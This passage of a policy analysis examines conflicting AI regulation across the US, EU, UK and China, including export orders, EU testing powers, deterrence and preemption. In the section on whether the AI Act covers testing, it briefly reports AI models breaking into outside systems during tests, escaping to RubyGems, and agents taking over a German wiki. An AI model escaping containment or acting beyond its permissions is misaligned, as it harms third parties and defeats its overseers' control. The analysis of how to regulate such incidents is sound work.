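European customers still lost a service they were paying for. Solicitors Journal (2026) points out that AI suppliers' standard contracts often treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control. The supplier may then stop providing the service, while the customer usually has to keep paying.

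ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's first offer. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September. The Institute had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to similar American organisations.

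The export order had ended two months earlier, so it does not directly explain why Anthropic reportedly skipped the UK tests. To resolve the dispute in June, Anthropic had promised the US government earlier access to its models and more of its staff's time. This may have made the company more cautious about foreign testers, but it did not respond to ITPro's questions. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson pointed out that the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

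Because British testing is voluntary, an American order could end it without putting the developer in breach of any British duty.

### The same order after 2 August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to use fines to enforce its demands for access to models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that a company complies when its documents are not enough to show this. The detailed rules for these tests took effect on 10 August.

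Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company, which has €20 billion in annual revenue, sells a frontier model in Europe. Reports of a dangerous flaw in the model worry US and EU officials. On 1 October the AI Office gives the company until 31 October to let the office's staff test the model. On 5 October the US Commerce Department sends the company an order like the one Anthropic received.

The company breaks the American order if it lets a Belgian official use the model without a licence, and breaks European law if it refuses. The two duties conflict as long as Commerce withholds a licence and the Commission insists on foreign testers, so the company would first try to get one of the authorities to give way.

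It could apply for a licence. Commerce granted the first exemptions in June, after 14 days, but Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as American, so the precedent offers little reassurance to a foreign regulator.

The company could also ask the European Commission for more time. The Commission's rules allow an extension if the company gives good reasons before the deadline and the delay would not harm the investigation. Even without an extension, the American order would end on 23 October if it lasted 18 days, as it did in June. The company could then admit the testers before the deadline without having broken either law.

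The Commission could also appoint Americans to do the testing, since its rules do not require outside experts to be European. A US citizen working in Boston could use the model without a licence. But the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer in the past 12 months, and many of the Americans who know frontier models best have worked with the companies that make them. The expert might also need a licence to send Brussels any working attack code the tests produced, although a general conclusion about the model's safety would probably be easier to share.

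If none of this worked by 31 October, the company would have to choose which law to break. As the US Department of Justice explains in a court filing, wilfully violating an order under the Export Control Reform Act is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also impose civil fines without proving intent, and can take away a company's right to export.

The European Commission could fine the company up to €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of revenue for refusing access, but Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% for this as well. The Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company could then challenge the fine in court.

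The Commission could also order the company to keep the model off the European market. This would make no difference if the company had already switched the model off worldwide to comply with the American order.

Leaving the EU would be an expensive way to avoid a fine, and might not work. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from Europe, it would give up €5 billion a year to avoid a single fine of at most €600 million. If it had already missed the deadline, it could still be fined after it left, because the Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

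The position is less clear if the company left before the AI Office asked for access. The AI Office could argue that it needed to check whether the company had complied while it was still selling in Europe. The company could reply that it no longer provided any model there. Article 92 does not settle the point. Withdrawing only the disputed model would cost much less and would weaken the case for urgent testing, but the AI Office might still want to know what the model could have done while Europeans were using it.

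The company would therefore probably obey Washington and risk the European fine. That fine could not make the company more careful with the model, because it would punish only obedience to American law. Europe would also lose its chance to inspect the model just when American officials thought it dangerous. Conflicting duties can leave a gap in oversight even when both governments have strict rules.

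### Other alleged conflicts

Other apparent contradictions between rules are real conflicts, differences in strictness, or friction, meaning extra cost or delay without contradictory duties.

| Rules that seem to clash | How a company could follow both | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety documents and keeping secrets | Black out the secret parts | Friction |
| Keeping safety records for five years in California and ten in the EU | Keep them for ten | Difference in strictness |
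| China's content rules and the rules of other markets | Offer a separate version in China | Friction |
| China's limits on handing over data and an EU demand for that data | Get approval from the Chinese government | Real conflict without approval |
| Deleting users' conversations and keeping them for a lawsuit | Use the exception for legal claims | Friction, or a real conflict if the exception does not apply |

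Duties to publish rarely conflict with duties to keep secrets, because lawmakers foresaw the problem. California lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger national security. The EU's code of practice tells companies to give the AI Office a full report on each model, but lets them remove anything that national security laws require them to keep secret. A company could therefore leave out the results of a classified American test without breaking its commitment under the code. Article 92 of the EU AI Act has no such exception for access to the model itself, so a conflict is more likely there.

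China requires chatbots offered to its public to avoid content that the government considers illegal. No American or European law requires a company to give Chinese users that content, so a developer can filter its service in China and leave it unfiltered elsewhere. A developer that sold one censored model everywhere might lose some customers. For example, a July 2025 order by President Trump directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and a model that refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings would probably not qualify. But the developer could sell those agencies a different model.

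China's rules on data are harder to reconcile with European law. Its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval. Suppose the AI Office asked Z.ai, a Chinese developer, for training records stored in Beijing. The AI Office can investigate companies and its findings can lead to fines, so the Chinese government could well treat it as a law enforcement body. If Z.ai could not get approval, it would have to break one law or the other. Outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese developer has already faced this choice over the Commission's formal questions of August 2026.

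In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because the New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. European law, however, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data needed for a legal claim. OpenAI could rely on that exception, but a European regulator might have doubted that it covered millions of conversations unrelated to the newspaper. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

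Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. This is company policy, so Anthropic would have to change it if a law required faster deletion. Legal obligations could conflict, however, if Commerce licensed the imaginary company on condition that it record everything foreign testers did, and the Commission ordered it to turn off its logs. The Commission can give such an order only where the test requires it, so it could remove the conflict by allowing the logs.

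Many complaints about AI rules concern problems that a company would face even under a single government, rather than contradictions between countries. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) compared more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, American states, China, Japan and South Korea. Two of the main difficulties it found were that laws require human control over systems designed to act by themselves, and that they give too little practical guidance on assessing risks.

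### Legal defences for a company caught between two states

A company that has broken one state's law to obey another's can argue that it had no choice, a defence lawyers call foreign compulsion. The American Law Institute's influential summary of US foreign relations law says that a court may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty if the company faced severe penalties abroad and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

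American courts apply this defence narrowly. In 1993 London reinsurers argued before the Supreme Court that British law allowed the conduct for which Americans were suing them. The court found no conflict, because British law did not require that conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both laws. Chinese vitamin C makers had fixed their export prices, and a jury's verdict against them led to a judgment of about $147 million, but in 2021 an appeals court threw the case out because it found that Chinese law had required them to coordinate prices.

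The imaginary company would have to make its argument in Europe. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice does not hold a company responsible if legislation left it no room to decide for itself, but the court too reads this defence narrowly. The leading cases concern the laws of EU countries, and it is uncertain whether the court would treat an American export order the same way. The company would have a much better chance of a reduced fine if it had applied for a licence, warned the Commission early and offered to let American experts do the tests.

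Governments sometimes pass blocking statutes, which forbid people to obey certain foreign laws, to try to protect companies from foreign orders. The EU's 1996 blocking statute covers a list of American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover the Export Control Reform Act, though the Commission could propose to widen the list.

A European blocking statute that covered American orders on AI could make matters worse for a developer, because its Irish subsidiary might then break European law by switching off a model on Washington's orders. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2021, after Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cancelled the phone contracts of an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The court held that such a cancellation could be invalid, but that judges must consider whether keeping the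 contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. A blocking statute is therefore more useful as a bargaining tool for a government than as protection for a company.

Courts can also limit their demands out of respect for another country's interests, a practice called comity. When foreign law forbids a company to hand over documents, American judges consider how important the documents are, whether the information is available elsewhere, and which country's interests would suffer more if its law were not followed. They can still order the company to produce the documents. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not take away an American court's power to demand it.

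These doctrines mostly help afterwards, in court, when a judge has time to weigh both sides. They would have done little to help Anthropic, which had 90 minutes to comply on a Friday evening.

### Why the home state usually prevails

The company's executives and engineers are in the United States, and its most important computers are under American control. The American government can arrest people, search offices and cut off exports within days, while the Commission has to send a request, wait for the deadline, write up its findings, hear the company's reply and defend its fine in court. American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so the Commission would have to collect from the company's property and sales in Europe.

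The kind of penalty also matters. A board can treat a €600 million fine as a cost and budget for it, but executives cannot treat a prison sentence that way. Even if the European fine were ten times larger, many executives would still obey the order that could send them to prison.

The home state's power is unusually effective over hosted models. Solicitors Journal compares the June order to American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the software was already spreading freely worldwide. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it had never given customers a copy. Once open-weight models with similar abilities become available, an order to one American company will do much less to keep those abilities from foreigners.

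A market state can win a conflict with a company's home state if it controls something the company can't do without, as the United States did with UBS, which needed access to dollars. Europe has no comparable leverage over American AI developers, though it has rich customers and could offer sites for data centres.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagree about how to reduce this dependence. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos or Fable, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. An American company with such a contract would still have to obey an export order, but if the order would cost American companies valuable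 business in Europe, the US government would have a reason to exempt European testers from the start.

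## Which failure each rule set is most likely to produce

Two governments can give a developer contradictory orders only if both regulate what it is doing. If neither does, the more likely problem is that nobody gives the developer a reason to be careful. Five questions, asked in order, help predict which failure a rule set will produce.

| Question | Answer | Failure it points to |
|---|---|---|
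| Does any rule reach the conduct? | No | Under-deterrence, because of a gap |
| | Unclear | Under-deterrence of bold companies and over-deterrence of cautious ones |
| Can a regulator see the conduct? | No | Under-deterrence, because the rule exists only on paper |
| Does the expected penalty match the harm? | Too low | Under-deterrence |
| | Too high, counting compliance costs | Over-deterrence |
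| Can one course of action satisfy every rule? | Yes, by repeating work | Duplication, which becomes over-deterrence if the work is costly |
| | No | Conflicting obligations |
| Can the developer serve one market differently, or leave it? | Yes | Over-deterrence in that market if users lose the product, and under-deterrence elsewhere if leaving removes the main penalty |
| | No | Over-deterrence everywhere if one market's rule is too strict, or a conflict the developer can't escape |

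The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones nearly irrelevant. A large fine deters nobody if the regulator never learns of the breach. The imaginary company with €20 billion in revenue is considering an €80 million precaution and could face an EU fine of €600 million. The fine would persuade the company to take the precaution only if it sees more than a 13.3% chance of paying the fine (80 ÷ 600). California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not persuade the company even if it were certain to pay.

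Suppose the European Commission has a 15% chance of catching the company and fining it €600 million over a product on sale, but only a 2% chance of doing so over an experiment in an American laboratory. The expected penalty is €90 million for the product and €12 million for the experiment. The law would then make the company careful at release but leave it careless during training, which here includes testing and internal use before release. The two stages therefore need separate assessments.

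### Verdicts on six rule sets

These verdicts treat the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force. The confidence refers to the likeliest failure.

| Rule set | Stage | Likeliest failure | Second likeliest | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules | Training | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | Medium | Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing, and the Commission can't enter American laboratories |
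| | Release | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | Low | Fines are large, but the AI Office has few experts and the US threatens to retaliate |
| US states' transparency laws | Training | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | High | Efficient models escape the compute threshold, and nobody outside has to check a model before training |
| | Release | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | High | Fines are tiny, and companies choose their own safety standards |
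| US export controls used model by model | Training | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | Medium | Orders restrict who may use a model, not how carefully a company trains it |
| | Release | Over-deterrence | Conflicting obligations | Medium | One order took two models away from everyone |
| Voluntary testing in the US and UK | Training | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | High | Companies decide what to show, and may never show a prototype |
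| | Release | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | Medium | Refusing carries no fine, though Washington has other ways to apply pressure |
| China's rules | Training | Under-deterrence | Conflicting obligations | Low | The rules for generative AI exempt research, but officials may supervise laboratories informally |
| | Release | Over-deterrence | Under-deterrence | Medium | Content rules hold back harmless services but do little about weights that people download abroad |
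| International commitments | Training | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | High | Nobody enforces them |
| | Release | Under-deterrence | Over-deterrence | High | Nobody enforces them, and companies that keep their promises may lose business to those that don't |

### Does European law cover testing?

Which failure the EU's rules are most likely to produce during training depends heavily on whether the AI Act applies before a model's release, which is disputed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that duties apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Yet the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that research and development before release fall outside the Act.

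In October 2026 it emerged that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. An unnamed Commission official then described a middle position to Euronews, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays. The Commission won't enforce the act during testing, but it considers the act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the act's main architects, also think that it leaves testing out, and want to close the gap, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*

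Other lawyers read the act more broadly. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they never released it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the act would cover internal use, and examines objections, including the exception for scientific research.

Even if the courts accept the official's position, the resulting rule would deter less than a duty that the Commission can enforce from the start. Suppose poor containment leads to an escape in one project out of twenty, and escapes are conspicuous enough to give the Commission an even chance of imposing the full €600 million fine. A company that neglects containment would expect to lose €15 million (600 × 1/20 × 1/2). If the Commission could inspect containment during testing, and had a one-in-ten chance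 of fining a careless company whether or not anything escaped, the expected penalty would be €60 million (600 × 1/10).

The Commission also has trouble finding out what happens in tests. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the act required, according to Soares. In a separate case, which OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. The Commission later acknowledged receiving a report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission's independent scientific advisers worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

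Confidence is only medium because the Commission has started to ask the right questions. Its first requests to developers cover whether they run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Commission has much clearer authority over the release of models, and can test the same product that customers use. Under-deterrence still seems slightly more likely than over-deterrence, because the AI Office has few technical staff and the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026). But outsiders can't tell whether developers think their chance of a fine is above or below the 13.3% in the example.

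### The other rule sets

The American state laws are most likely to produce under-deterrence, and this verdict is the easiest to defend because the fines are so small. The laws also miss some of the incidents that worry people most. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that current laws would not cover the takeover of the German wiki.

Export controls, by contrast, regulate who gets access. A careless laboratory that employs only Americans can comply fully with an export order. But if the Commerce Department had sent its June 2026 letter while Anthropic was still training the models, the company's foreign researchers would have had to stop working on them until they had a licence. Over-deterrence could therefore also occur during training.

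The case for over-deterrence at release rests on that one order, so confidence in it is medium. If the flaw was as dangerous as David Sacks believed, withdrawing Fable 5 for a few weeks may have been worthwhile, though the nationality test was still a poor tool. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence.

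Export controls also make it harder for developers to refuse the US government's voluntary tests. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that the company called this a short-term step. No law required it, but the company had just seen what Commerce could do to a rival. If officials often made such requests without good reason, voluntary testing could delay useful models. Britain has not used comparable powers, so the main danger there is that companies skip the tests.

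Völkerrechtsblog points out that companies in China depend on how officials choose to interpret the rules, which increases the risk of selective enforcement. A company that can't predict what officials will punish has a reason to censor more than the rules require, or to keep a harmless product off the market.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) identifies conflicts between Chinese and European rules, but most of those it lists look avoidable. It contrasts Europe's requirement that people be able to override an AI system with China's requirement to monitor content in line with state policy. A company could build a system that meets both requirements. The paper also describes the protection of trade secrets as incompatible with China's duty to file information about algorithms. A company may lose a valuable secret by filing, but it usually breaks no law by disclosing its own secret.

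International commitments can fail even when a company keeps them, because a rival may release an equally dangerous model anyway.

### Gaps in training, conflicts at release?

In training, under-deterrence is the most likely failure of all six rule sets, which fits the expectation that there will be gaps where few governments have a say. Dozens of governments have a say over release, but the verdicts do not support the expectation that release suffers mainly from duplication and conflict.

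When a model is released, under-deterrence is still the most likely failure for four of the rule sets. The exceptions, export controls and China's rules, are most likely to over-deter, and in each case a single government causes this without duplication. Many governments could regulate a released model, but most have no specific rules for frontier models. Those that do often ask for similar documents or threaten fines that a large developer can ignore.

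Where several rules do apply, companies can usually satisfy them all by doing more. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for complying with AI rules in Canada, found that Canadian requirements mostly add to one another rather than conflict. This is only weak evidence about frontier models because it covers general AI rules in one country. The restricted first release of Mythos is more directly relevant because, as Mondaq points out, it matched the staged access for vetted users that EU guidance on systemic risk recommends.

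Training can also create conflicts, since a European demand for Z.ai's training records could clash with Chinese law. The conflicts that have come closest to happening are about who may use or inspect a model or see its records, and a government can make such demands before or after release.

### Two failures from one law

The same law can be too weak for one company and too harsh for another. The maximum EU fine is 3% of the imaginary company's revenue, but for a start-up with €50 million in revenue it is €15 million, or 30% of its revenue.

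If each company sees a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine for ignoring a rule, the law under-deters the large company, which could cause a disaster, and over-deters the start-up, whose translation model could hardly cause one. The large company expects to lose €60 million by ignoring the rule, so it skips a containment system that costs €80 million and is worth €100 million to the world. The start-up expects to lose €1.5 million, so it spends €1 million on documents that prevent only €100,000 of harm.

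Raising the maximum percentage while keeping the €15 million figure would put more pressure on the large company without affecting the start-up. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so it would probably fine the start-up much less than €15 million, but a cautious founder might not want to rely on that. The revenue test in the American state laws spares small companies most of this burden.

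### What would change the verdicts

Cheaper training could increase under-deterrence or over-deterrence, depending on why it becomes cheaper. If developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, more models with dangerous abilities will fall below the compute thresholds, and under-deterrence will become more certain under both European and state rules. If each operation becomes cheaper instead, more small companies will be able to afford 10^25 operations and will come under the EU's strictest duties. Over-deterrence could then become the most likely European failure at release. The state verdicts would change less, because the state rules also have a revenue test.

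If Chinese developers published weights that could help people cause a catastrophe, the verdict on Chinese releases would change to under-deterrence, because the harm from those downloads would outweigh the loss from releasing a chatbot in Shanghai a few months late. Better open-weight models would also make over-deterrence by American export controls more certain, because customers would lose access to a withdrawn model while foreigners could download an equally capable one.

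The escapes of 2026 have not produced a federal safety law. If an accident killed hundreds of people, the federal government, the EU and several states might each demand their own approval before release, with no time to agree on common tests. Over-deterrence could then become the most likely failure of the EU and state rules on release. Training might remain under-deterred for longer, because governments can pass a law in weeks but need much more time to hire people who can inspect a laboratory.

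**A binding US federal law.** A law that required outside checks before training could change more of the training verdicts than anything else on this list, because the US government can send inspectors into American laboratories. It would also make testing mandatory, though British tests would stay voluntary. A law that covered only emergencies would do less. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). That could at least give officials an alternative to export orders, so they would not have to sort users by nationality. If federal approval before release were added to the existing state and EU rules, delays could make over-deterrence the most likely failure at release.

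**A large EU fine** would make other developers take the Commission more seriously. If the imaginary company raised its estimate of the chance of being fined from 5% to 15%, it would buy the €80 million precaution. Over-deterrence, especially of small developers, would then become the more likely European failure at release. The conclusion about training would change only if the fine punished conduct before release and courts upheld it. If the United States retaliated and the Commission backed down, companies would have even less to fear than before.

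**Worse relations between states** would make conflicting obligations much more likely. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's months of negotiation over testing Mythos could happen again, Boursorama reports. If Washington routinely barred foreign testers while the Commission used its new power to demand access, conflicting obligations would become the most likely failure of export controls at release. They might also replace over-deterrence as the second most likely failure of European rules.

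### Forecasts that disagree

Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules. That would mean more over-deterrence at release than the table suggests. So far, companies have mostly been able to adapt by launching later or blocking some users, but the prediction could be right if governments start to regulate the contents of training data, which a company can't change with a filter. Lancieri and colleagues worry most that companies could persuade governments everywhere to adopt permissive rules, which would be under-deterrence.

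Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, expects the gap between European and American rules to push some AI development into countries with weaker rules, and compliance costs to squeeze smaller companies. Fattahi also argues that worldwide harmonisation is unlikely without a major incident and that multinationals can't build a single compliance programme. The second claim is too strong for frontier developers, who can reuse much of their compliance work. Fattahi expected the first big enforcement actions on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, to follow from rules due in August 2026. That forecast has already missed, because the main rules for those uses now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

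A Völkerrechtsblog essay predicts that uncertain liability will cause delays, and compares them to over-compliance in the early years of Europe's data protection law. Such delays are plausible for a mid-sized company with a small legal department, but the essay gives no example of a frontier developer that delayed a model for this reason.

The disagreement over export controls is about whether June's order was a one-off. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of individual decisions can come to function as a rule that nobody has debated in public. If so, over-deterrence could continue even without another shutdown, because developers would hold models back to avoid a similar order.

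The Commission denies that its rules under-deter dangerous testing. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules suit the situation. The Commission also says that several companies, which it did not name, have already complied with its requests. Benifei agrees that the AI Office has strong powers over models on the market, but told Soares that it needs more political backing, money and technical expertise to use those powers.

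## How recognition, preemption and joint oversight change the failures

More money and staff would help the AI Office find violations, but they would not stop three American states from asking for the same page of text, or keep an American export order from blocking a Belgian tester. To solve problems like these, governments have to change how their rules fit together. A regulator can accept compliance with another jurisdiction's rules in place of compliance with its own (recognition). A higher level of government can displace the laws of a lower one (preemption). Several regulators can also investigate and test together (joint oversight).

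### How the US and EU came to accept each other's derivatives rules

Financial regulators have tried the first approach, substituted compliance, on a large scale for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Derivatives spread losses between banks in the 2008 crisis. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that firms should report derivatives trades to the authorities and put standard ones through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either goes bankrupt. The United States passed its law in 2010 and the EU in 2012, and each applied its rules to many trades with the other's firms.

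*Legal Fragmentation, Extraterritoriality and Uncertainty in Global Financial Regulation* (Lehmann, 2017) found that the result had gaps, duplication and conflicts. A hedge fund could escape both sets of rules by moving its headquarters and selling its shares only in countries with weaker ones, even though its collapse might hurt banks everywhere. Firms had to report the same trade to American and European authorities in different formats, so they paid for two reporting systems and neither authority saw the whole market. The two sides also disagreed about margin, the collateral that firms set aside against losses. Some Asian firms left the American market and traded only in the EU.

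A firm that must hold €10 million under one margin rule and €12 million under another can meet both by holding €12 million, although Lehmann calls the rules contradictory. Clearing came closer to a real conflict, because a trade can go through only one clearing house. If American law required a clearing house registered in the United States, European law required one that the EU recognised, and no clearing house was both, a bank in New York and a bank in Paris could not lawfully make the trade.

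In July 2013 the European Commission and the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, agreed in principle to defer to each other's rules where the rules had similar effects. That December the CFTC accepted some of the EU's rules on how dealers manage risk and keep records. The two sides accepted each other's supervision of clearing houses in March 2016, after years of argument about how much collateral clearing houses should collect. They accepted each other's margin rules for trades outside clearing houses in October 2017, and each other's trading platforms that December.

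The process took more than eight years from the G20 agreement, although both governments wanted the same reforms and each had a regulator with the legal power to make a deal. Part of the delay was simply the time the EU took to write its rules. Lehmann mentions that the United States offered to accept the EU's margin rules before they were finished.

Lehmann thinks uncertainty causes as much trouble as selfishness, because regulators don't know which rules work or whether other countries will enforce theirs. He proposes having multinational panels judge whether two countries' rules lead to comparable outcomes. If a panel found that they did, the countries would have to recognise each other's rules. A panel on AI could compare how much testing two laws require, but it would struggle to compare outcomes, because nobody yet knows how much any testing rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

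Recognition reduces duplication and some conflicts, but it can weaken deterrence. The imaginary company with €20 billion in revenue expects to pay €60.2 million if it skips a precaution, nearly all of it to the EU. If the Commission accepted compliance with American state laws and stopped checking for itself, the expected penalty would fall to €0.2 million. If it accepted the company's American documents but kept its own power to test and fine, the expected penalty would remain €60.2 million.

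### Acceptance clauses in the state laws

The state frontier laws already contain a limited form of recognition. Under California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. New York's regulator has the same power and must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois has a similar clause.

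In California and New York, these clauses cover only incident reports, so developers would still have to produce a framework and a report on each new model for each state. The clauses also recognize only federal rules, so a developer that has already reported an incident to the EU AI Office must still report it to the states.

No federal reporting law exists yet, but the proposed AI Kill Switch Act shows how the clauses might work. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about an incident. California also allows 15 days but New York allows only three, so California might accept the federal rule while New York refused it. Both states might refuse it, however, because the bill leaves out incidents that occur during structured testing.

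A federal rule can qualify even if it doesn't require reports to go to the states. New York could designate such a rule and then receive no report of an incident in Manhattan. The company would save a few hours of work, but the state would lose its main source of information. That seems a bad trade unless the federal agency passes the reports on.

The clauses could also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. A state may designate a federal guidance document as a way to comply with its law, and once a developer chose to comply that way, the state attorney general could enforce the guidance against it.

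### Could Brussels accept an American safety framework?

Unlike the EU's derivatives law, the AI Act has no procedure for declaring another country's rules for frontier models equivalent. But a company that doesn't follow the EU's code of practice may show that it complies with the act by other adequate means, and it could send the AI Office the safety framework it wrote for California as evidence.

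The Commission could probably accept much of such a document. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus that rules for frontier AI should centre on writing and publishing safety frameworks. The company would have to add the parts that only Europe requires, such as how it handles large-scale manipulation.

Accepting the framework as proof of safety would be much riskier. California lets a company choose its own level of acceptable risk, so if the EU treated compliance with California's law as enough, the company would in effect set its own standard in Europe too.

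A federal law with safety standards set by the government would be easier for the EU to recognise, because it would be closer to the EU's own rules. The Commission could also negotiate with a single American agency, as it did in the derivatives talks, rather than with state offices in Sacramento, New York and Springfield.

### Preemption without a federal law

According to Mondaq, federal law can displace state law in three ways. Congress can expressly preempt state law, it can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, or a state law can conflict with a federal one. An executive order cannot preempt state laws directly.

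Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. A 2025 budget bill included a 10-year moratorium on these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would probably have blocked all three state frontier laws. None was in force yet, though New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June.

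President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that these efforts had not produced a federal statute by late November.

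Federal pressure against a state bill can leave a gap in regulation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's senators may have had their own reasons to oppose it, but the bill's duties never took effect, and Congress had passed none to replace them.

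Mondaq expects the most promising court challenges to be against laws that a state can't confine to its own territory. California's SB 53 looks more vulnerable to such a challenge than New York's act, which applies only to models with some connection to the state.

### The federal bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed preemption bill, a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have strengthened federal oversight in exchange for limits on state regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted 200 days could have cost $200 million, far more than any state can collect for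 it. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have received $300 million over three years, or ten times its present annual budget. The bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its preemption made it harmful on balance. The draft would have overridden more state law than it replaced. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office expected it to override a California law on publishing summaries of training data. According to ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

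Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to publish information about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. In November Trahan announced a revision that would keep state laws in force if they protect people better than the federal law does.

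*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by 4 December. None would override stronger state laws, and all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

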